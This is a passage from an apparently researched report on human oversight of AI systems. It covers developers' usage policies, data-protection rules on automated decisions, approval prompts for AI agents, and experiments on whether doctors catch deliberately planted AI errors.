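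OpenAI gives its customers more discretion. A doctor who helped write a health app's instructions but never saw a conversation might count as an appropriately involved professional. For high-stakes actions, the policy requires human review but does not require the reviewer to be qualified, so a school administrator could presumably approve an AI-drafted exclusion from school without training in how to make such decisions. The broad wording has an advantage: it covers "transactions" and "submissions" as well as decisions, so it applies to many things an AI agent might do.

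Anthropic's rule also has exceptions. Customers may act without review if the AI's recommendation is wholly favourable to the person, for example to pay an insurance claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered. A partial approval still needs review. California's law on health insurers similarly distinguishes approvals from refusals. Under Anthropic's rule, essays in final exams also need review, but multiple-choice papers do not, and the rule does not cover weekly homework.

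Anthropic accepts monitoring in place of approval for each action when a model controls physical equipment, including devices that give people drugs. If a model controls an insulin pump this way, a qualified person must be able to observe the pump and stop it at any time. The pump must enter or hold a safe state if it loses its connection, and something other than the model must enforce the dose limits. These requirements suit a device that adjusts insulin through the night better than the Spanish regulator's advice to validate each dose.

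Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their oversight rules. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which describes an earlier version of its policy, applied the high-risk requirements only to output that consumers see. The current policy also covers decisions a business makes about an individual, such as a recruiter's ranking of applicants. OpenAI once prohibited tailored medical advice "without review by a qualified professional", as quoted in *API usage policy*, a thread on its developer forum. The developer who started the thread had built an app in which the model acted as an "expert longevity doctor", and was worried about the review requirement. OpenAI's current policy requires a professional to be involved but does not clearly require them to review each message. It also bans customers from implying that an AI holds professional credentials, so the app's use of the word "doctor" would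 still be a problem.

### Health questions in consumer chatbots

Both developers also offer health features directly to the public. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI said doctors had helped develop the feature and that it was not for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic introduced connections to health records the same month.

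Suppose a woman has muscle pain, uploads her cholesterol results and asks whether to stop taking her statin. If she asks through a clinic's app built on Claude, a qualified person must review the answer before she sees it, because it interprets her symptoms and advises her about a medicine. If she asks Claude directly, no clinician reviews the answer. The model, the question and the risk could be the same in both cases, but a professional checks the answer only when she already has a clinic.

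Anthropic applies its policy to people who use its own apps, and none of the listed exclusions covers advice that someone seeks for herself. Taken literally, the policy would require her to have a qualified person check the answer before she read it, which Anthropic can hardly have intended. OpenAI's latest wording avoids this problem by restricting people who build or offer tools that advise "others". Its October 2025 version prohibited the "provision" of such advice, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that many users thought the chatbot would stop answering medical and legal questions. The chatbot continued to answer them. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* interprets the October revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

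There is a decent case for letting people ask AI health questions without professional review. Many cannot easily see a doctor, and requiring a professional to review every answer would end a free service that can explain a test result at any hour. People have also long looked up their symptoms in books and search engines without supervision. But a book cannot read someone's medical records and advise her on her own prescription. Both developers want a professional involved when another company offers this kind of advice, and it is hard to see why a patient needs one less when the developer offers it.

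The developers enforce these policies themselves. Anthropic uses automated detection and monitoring, and can warn customers or slow, limit or end their access. OpenAI also monitors use and can withdraw access, subject to appeal. Monitoring can reveal a request for a banned weapon, but it is poorly suited to checking whether a person has read the AI's answers. If a nurse at the clinic spent two seconds approving each of 400 AI answers a day, Anthropic would see much the same traffic as if she had read them all. Anthropic could ask the clinic for records, but it would have a conflict of interest because the clinic is a paying customer.

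The patient is not a party to the clinic's contract with Anthropic and probably could not enforce it. If she uses the chatbot herself, the terms tend to work against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers to shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted there, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine isn't their doctor or lawyer. The FDA can treat software that advises patients as a medical device whatever its terms of service, but until regulators act, the user is the only person who checks the answer.

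### Automated decisions about people

Data protection law offers more when an organisation uses AI to judge someone. It applies across sectors and to any kind of software, so a company cannot avoid it by using a general-purpose assistant instead of a specialised product. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to score 300 job applicants, then rejects the bottom 200, spending 12 seconds on each and looking only at the score. She has technically made every decision, but the EU, the UK and California each have a test for whether her involvement counts.

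#### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

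The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in 2019, when the GDPR still applied there, that human input had to be "meaningful" and that a decision did not fall outside Article 22 just because someone had "rubber-stamped" it. On that test, the 12 seconds the recruiter spent would not take her employer's decision outside Article 22.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the article's scope in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

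The score still falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection in which the agency would escape the rule and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. They did not set a threshold for "strongly". The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells applicant scores to employers, though perhaps less easily to the developer of a general-purpose assistant that a recruiter uses to score applicants.

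#### The UK's 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. The statutory test is now "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached a decision by profiling. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

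Employers may now let software reject applicants without human review if they tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. A significant decision based even partly on such data needs meaningful human involvement, unless the person has explicitly consented or the organisation meets narrower conditions based on contract or law.

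The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what a reviewer should do. She should:

- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

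The reviewer should meet these criteria for every person and before the decision takes effect. The ICO does not consider spot checks sufficient, because some people's cases would never be checked. Helping to design the system does not count either. If a British company copied the last phase of Utah's prescription trial, in which doctors check at most a tenth of renewals, the unchecked renewals would probably count as solely automated decisions.

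The recruiter closely resembles a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. A hiring manager has been trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on those the software has marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could see their answers and had the power to decide differently. Decisions about the green candidates may have had meaningful human involvement.

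Most of the employers the ICO contacted believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated. This mistake leaves applicants worse off than open automation would, because nobody really considers their applications and the employer, thinking a person is deciding, doesn't provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

Like exam appeals, the safeguards help only people who suspect a mistake, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the successful ones scored.

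The legal test could also change, because ministers can specify by regulations, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to accept spot checks, or to rule them out more firmly than guidance can. The ICO plans to use its guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, but in November 2026 it still described that guidance as forthcoming.

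#### California's regulations

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

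A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The recruiter fails this test because she did not analyse the scores or look at anything else, even though she may well understand the scores and be free to ignore them.

Her employer would then have to notify applicants before using the technology, explain its use on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. One exception to the opt-out is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. This is close to the UK's approach, which lets an organisation choose between real review before a decision and a right to challenge it afterwards. California's rules apply to larger businesses covered by the state's privacy law, so they do not apply to a public university's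 admissions office.

All three tests depend on what the reviewer did, and the time spent on each case is a useful clue. Nobody can weigh a CV, a set of answers and a score in 12 seconds, and an employer's software probably already records how long each application stayed open.

### Agents and approval prompts

These tests are easiest to apply when one person might review one decision, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions in a row. To move a patient's hospital appointment, it might search her email, check her calendar, log in to the booking site, cancel the old slot and reserve a new one. Users can control an agent in three main ways.

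An approval prompt makes the agent ask the user before it acts. This works well for a clear question, such as whether to cancel Tuesday's appointment, but badly if the agent asks at every step. Sixty prompts at ten seconds each would take ten minutes, which is probably longer than the user would need to move the appointment herself.

Permission limits restrict what the agent can do. The patient might let it read her calendar but not her email, or set a spending cap of £50. These limits still apply when she isn't paying attention, but she has to set them before she knows what the task will involve. If they are too tight, the agent keeps failing or requesting more access, and she may end up giving it full access.

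A stop control puts her on the loop by letting her interrupt the agent while it works, but it helps only if she notices the problem in time. Stopping the agent after it has cancelled the old slot will not get the slot back. A sensible design would therefore reserve approval prompts for steps that are costly or hard to undo, and rely on permission limits for the rest.

The best data on approval come from programmers. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure does not show how many users approved prompts without reading them, because a careful user would also approve nearly all of the agent's proposals if nearly all were harmless. Only a test with planted bad proposals would distinguish careful users from careless ones.

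An Anthropic study published the month before found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent, which may be reasonable for people who can read and test code. Their behavior is a poor guide to how well the hospital patient would supervise an agent using her medical records and bank card.

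Approval prompts also show the user only one step at a time. An agent may ask to open a file of test results, then to search the web, then to send a message to a clinic. Each request looks harmless, but together these steps could send the user's medical history to the wrong people. The same problem arises with decisions about people. If an agent rejects half of a landlord's prospective tenants at an early step, and the landlord carefully approves the final choice from those who remain, he has not reviewed any of the early rejections. The ICO insists on human involvement in every decision, which suggests that those rejections would count as solely automated.

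### What regulators expect of agents

Regulators have so far mostly applied existing law to AI agents. The EU AI Act has no separate category for them, so its human oversight rule covers an agent only if the agent is part of a high-risk system. In the UK, the ICO published an early report on agents in January 2026, though not as formal guidance. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI*, the ICO is concerned that human oversight becomes harder as agents act more autonomously in less predictable environments.

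In March, the UK regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications published a joint paper that described five levels of autonomy. According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), the four regulators agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply to agents. On 8 October the ICO, the data protection regulator, published a call for evidence that included its current expectations on automated decisions, accountability and data security. The call is not binding, but the ICO will use the responses, due by 20 November, in the planned statutory code.

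The ICO has been firmest about responsibility. Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). In a November report on online advertising, ICO (2026) added that an organisation remains responsible when an agent handles its campaign, and told organisations to get evidence of how their suppliers' systems work instead of relying on labels or contractual assurances alone. That is good advice for the clinic with the Claude app too, but it does little to help someone who runs an agent at home.

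Developers place responsibility on whoever uses the agent. Anthropic, for example, holds users responsible for what the agents they build or deploy do, including through browsers and connected systems. This is easier to defend when the user is a company with engineers and logs than when the user is a patient who approved a prompt she did not understand.

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails he wants countries to adopt. One is that AI should do what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester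 Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion before then.

For now this is a principle that creates no duty for developers or deployers. Burnham's main concern was AI that could improve itself without human direction, which is closer to what the Code of Practice calls loss of control than to a doctor checking a prescription. To turn the principle into a rule for everyday assistants and agents, negotiators would have to decide whether the developer, a regulator or the user must be able to step in.

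## Experiments on whether doctors and teachers catch AI errors

Most oversight rules assume that a competent reviewer will notice when an AI system is wrong. Agreement rates, such as the 91% in Utah's prescription trial, cannot confirm this, so researchers test reviewers on cases with known answers and deliberately make some of the AI's advice wrong.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations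 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice the second group received was sound. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the physicians still diagnosed about 62% of them correctly. Their catch rate was probably lower, because physicians who never read the wrong advice could diagnose a case correctly without catching an error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the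 rest did as well as the group with good advice, those who consulted it diagnosed only about half of the flawed cases correctly.

The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice at all.

In one experiment, experienced radiologists coped better with wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones did, but their accuracy still fell sharply. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

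### Correct advice that doctors don't use

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting correct output. In an older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, tested whether a language model helped physicians with difficult cases. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, the 2024 results were 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. Some physicians may have gained little because they rejected the model's correct answers, and others because they asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

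AI has improved much since then. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before diagnosing them. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

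*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that the study did not test specialists, who would normally handle the hardest of these cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation cannot establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a study with a US medical centre in which real patients will use the system.

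According to another Chinese article, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the work. One patient had leg weakness, repeated falls, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 used alone pursued nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. This internal challenge helps, but the same model proposes and challenges each diagnosis, so it may miss its own errors.

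Microsoft compared physicians with the AI but did not test how well physicians could check its diagnoses. Recognising a wrong diagnosis can be easier than finding the right one, so a score of 36% does not mean that physicians would catch only 36% of the AI's errors. Still, these generalists probably could not reliably identify the 17% of hard cases the system got wrong without also rejecting correct diagnoses among the other 83%.

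### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *o* the rate at which she wrongly overrides correct outputs. The errors that remain after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 500 errors leaves 200. If she also wrongly overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 285 errors. The total is 485, or 4.85%, which is barely lower than the rate without review. If the AI improves so that only 2% of its outputs are wrong, a reviewer working at the same rates leaves 80 errors and adds 294. The final error rate is then 3.74%, nearly double the rate without review.

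| AI error rate | After review, with 3% wrong overrides | After review, with 0.5% wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 4.85% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 3.74% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

*Both columns assume a catch rate of 60%.*

Review reduces the number of errors only if the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *o*/(*c* + *o*), where *c* is the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer catches and *o* is the share of right ones the reviewer overrides. For the reviewer with 3% wrong overrides, that threshold is 4.8%. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists caught about 46% of the wrong suggestions and overrode about 18% of the right ones, so the threshold is 28%. In the Pakistani trial it is roughly 13%, assuming that physicians caught 62% of the errors and that every wrong answer in the group with good advice was a wrong override.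 The estimates from both experiments are rough. For instance, choosing between neighbouring breast X-ray categories is partly a matter of judgement, so many of the radiologists' overrides might have done no harm in a clinic.

As AI systems improve, a hospital gains less from teaching reviewers to find errors and more from preventing wrong overrides. With an AI error rate of 2%, raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% would reduce the final error rate only from 3.74% to 3.14%. Cutting wrong overrides from 3% to 0.5% instead would reduce it to 1.29%. A hospital could require a second opinion before an override takes effect, which would add little work if overrides were rare.

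Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. The study didn't involve AI, but a reviewer looking for one wrong output in 200 faces much the same difficulty. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong therefore probably overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice.

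The formula gives all errors equal weight, but some do more harm than others. Suppose that each AI error the reviewer misses does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, perhaps because her overrides usually just lead to an extra test. With an AI error rate of 2%, she would cut the total harm by about 45%, even though she nearly doubled the number of errors. If her overrides delayed urgent treatment, she could increase the total harm instead. A hospital therefore has to look at which errors its doctors catch and which they introduce.

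The formula also leaves out accountability and patients' wishes. A patient may reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of error to have a doctor make the decision, though that choice would be easier to defend if the hospital told the patient the risk.

### Remedies

Training is the remedy that legislators mention most often. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

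A second trial tested a warning signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six fictitious patients with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

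This is the most encouraging result among the remedies, and hospitals could copy it cheaply. But the colours came from the average judgement of three language models from different families, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion from other AI systems. Those systems may fairly easily spot errors planted by a researcher. They could be less useful on a hard case that they all get wrong in the same way, where a green light would make the physician less careful. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which of them helped.

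Explanations of AI predictions have helped clinicians catch errors in some experiments but not in others. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians fictitious cases of acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting what had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have made clinicians suspicious. Written reasoning from a language model may work better, and in one vignette experiment it helped physicians correct the model's mistakes. Doctors can check a stated reason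 against the patient's notes more easily than they can interpret a coloured patch on an X-ray.

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar techniques on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The techniques made people less likely to follow wrong advice than simple explanations did, but participants liked the techniques less. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found another drawback among 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

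Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer may therefore catch more of its errors but also wrongly override more of its correct answers. Deciding first makes most sense when the AI is often wrong, or when a missed error would do much more harm than an unnecessary change. It also takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself, which removes much of the saving that justified using the AI.

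Planted errors can measure all of this in real work. Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can insert test cases without noticeably changing the mix that radiologists see. They did not test whether this made the radiologists more alert. For an AI system, a hospital would need to plant correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so that it could also measure how often radiologists wrongly override the AI.

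#### Reviewing only some cases

Reviewers should probably concentrate on outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI with a 2% error rate marks a tenth of its outputs as uncertain, and these contain 60% of its errors. Then 12% of the marked outputs are wrong, so reviewing them is worthwhile even for someone who wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs. Checking only the marked outputs lowers the overall error rate to about 1.5%, while checking everything raises it to 3.74%.

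This works only if the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. In the example, 40% of the errors are in outputs that nobody reads, so a hospital would also need random checks like those Texas uses for its state tests.

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a related idea in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every X-ray. The researchers randomly assigned women to standard screening or to screening in which AI rated each X-ray for risk. One radiologist read those with lower ratings, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists saw the AI's ratings and the areas it had marked as suspicious. The first results, which Lång and colleagues published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, covered about 80,000 women. AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard screening, and needed 44% fewer readings.

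Some of the extra cancers the method detected might never have caused harm, so its higher detection rate does not prove that it missed fewer dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of which an earlier reading might have found. Among more than 105,000 women, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that the AI version was not meaningfully worse.

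MASAI is stronger evidence than any of the vignette experiments because it followed real patients for two years. It supports replacing the second reader with AI for most X-rays. It does not show that screening would be safe without the first reader, because a radiologist still read every image.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

An overseer who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at doing the task without it. Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying this because clinics record how often each doctor finds adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the video while the doctors, called endoscopists, search the bowel. Researchers can compare how often endoscopists find adenomas without AI before and after a clinic starts using it.

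*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed them without AI, some in the three months before their centre introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

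A drop of about a fifth in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The endoscopists also still had AI for some procedures, so those they did without it may have involved a different mix of patients.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which correlates with finding adenomas.

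| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate was also higher after the AI was removed than before they had it, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist performed each colonoscopy. The experienced endoscopists' detection rate hardly changed in any phase.

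The Norwegian results make a large loss of skill less likely but do not rule out a smaller one. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but its own interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps with it. The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so improvement with practice could have hidden a small decline.

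The effect on trainees may be different again, because they have less skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and found that those who had learned with AI had better results later. The group was very small, and trainees may learn where to look from highlighted polyps in a way that they don't from a ready-made diagnosis, so the result may not apply to junior doctors who read a language model's conclusions.

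All these studies also concern a tool that monitors a procedure while the doctor performs it herself. An overseer who only approves finished outputs gets much less practice and could lose more skill.

### What to test with teachers

The medical experiments give only an indirect idea of how well teachers catch AI errors, and two randomised trials of AI help for teaching staff did not measure this. The Education Endowment Foundation's trial in England measured teachers' planning time and the quality of their materials. In the US, *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2024) studied 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils in online maths lessons. Some tutors could ask a language model for suggestions, then edit, replace or ignore them before replying to the pupil. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

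This is good evidence that AI advice can help less experienced staff even when some of it is poor. The tutors evidently noticed some problems, because they told the researchers that some suggestions did not suit the pupil's age. But the researchers did not plant errors, and pupils' results cannot show how many bad suggestions the tutors passed on.

In an equivalent of the Pakistani trial, teachers would mark a set of essays for which an AI had produced marks and comments, some of them deliberately wrong. One group would mark each essay before seeing the AI's mark, another would see it first, and a third would have no AI, to measure the mistakes teachers make without it. Researchers would count the wrong AI marks that teachers corrected and the right ones they changed.

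A wrong mark is harder to define than a wrong diagnosis. Two good examiners can differ by several marks on a history essay, so an AI mark that is two marks too high might not count as an error. Researchers could ask a panel to agree on a range of acceptable marks, then plant marks well outside it. Comments are easier to test. If the AI tells a pupil that the First World War began in 1915, or praises a quotation that does not appear in her essay, the teacher either removes the statement or lets it through.

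The trial would also need realistic conditions, because a teacher who reads every essay when given six and 75 minutes may not do so when given 90 on a Sunday evening. Researchers should give some teachers a summary of the AI's marks across the class, to see whether it helps them notice errors they couldn't detect from any single essay.

### Checks after a system goes live

A hospital can tell whether review helps only if it knows how often its AI makes errors, how often its doctors catch them and how often they override correct outputs. The published evidence suggests that few hospitals measure all three. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but no study reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system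 after launch.

The finding does not fully support Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends once the software goes live. Some of those hospitals may have had arrangements that the researchers did not describe, and doctors presumably kept checking outputs in their ordinary work. The hospitals seem to lack a set routine for collecting doctors' corrections and acting on them.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases and found limited direct evidence on monitoring after launch. In the UK, *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* reviewed two past NHS deployments and found that paperwork on data and procurement was more complete than plans for monitoring the system or deciding when to stop it. It also found that procedures for handling disagreements between clinicians and the AI were unclear. A doctor who catches an error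 but does not know whom to tell can protect her own patient, while her colleagues keep receiving the same wrong advice.

There is also often little information about the tools themselves. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared or approved in the US to registered prospective trials. Only three of the devices were evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmission.

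Continuing oversight is feasible, however. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent built into electronic health records and overseen through a single system that combines controlled experiments, clinicians' live feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking. Clinicians do not have to review everything. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, warns that reviewing every message would tire clinicians and cause errors, while occasional unplanned checks would miss important failures. It recommends asking how reviewers select conversations and whether their findings lead to changes in the system.

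Studies of AI scribes have often measured how much time the scribes save, but not how many of their mistakes doctors correct before signing the notes. The paper on the health-record agent cites an evaluation of 8,527 appointments that recorded how long clinicians spent on notes and how burnt out they felt, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians found occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to describe or resolve them.
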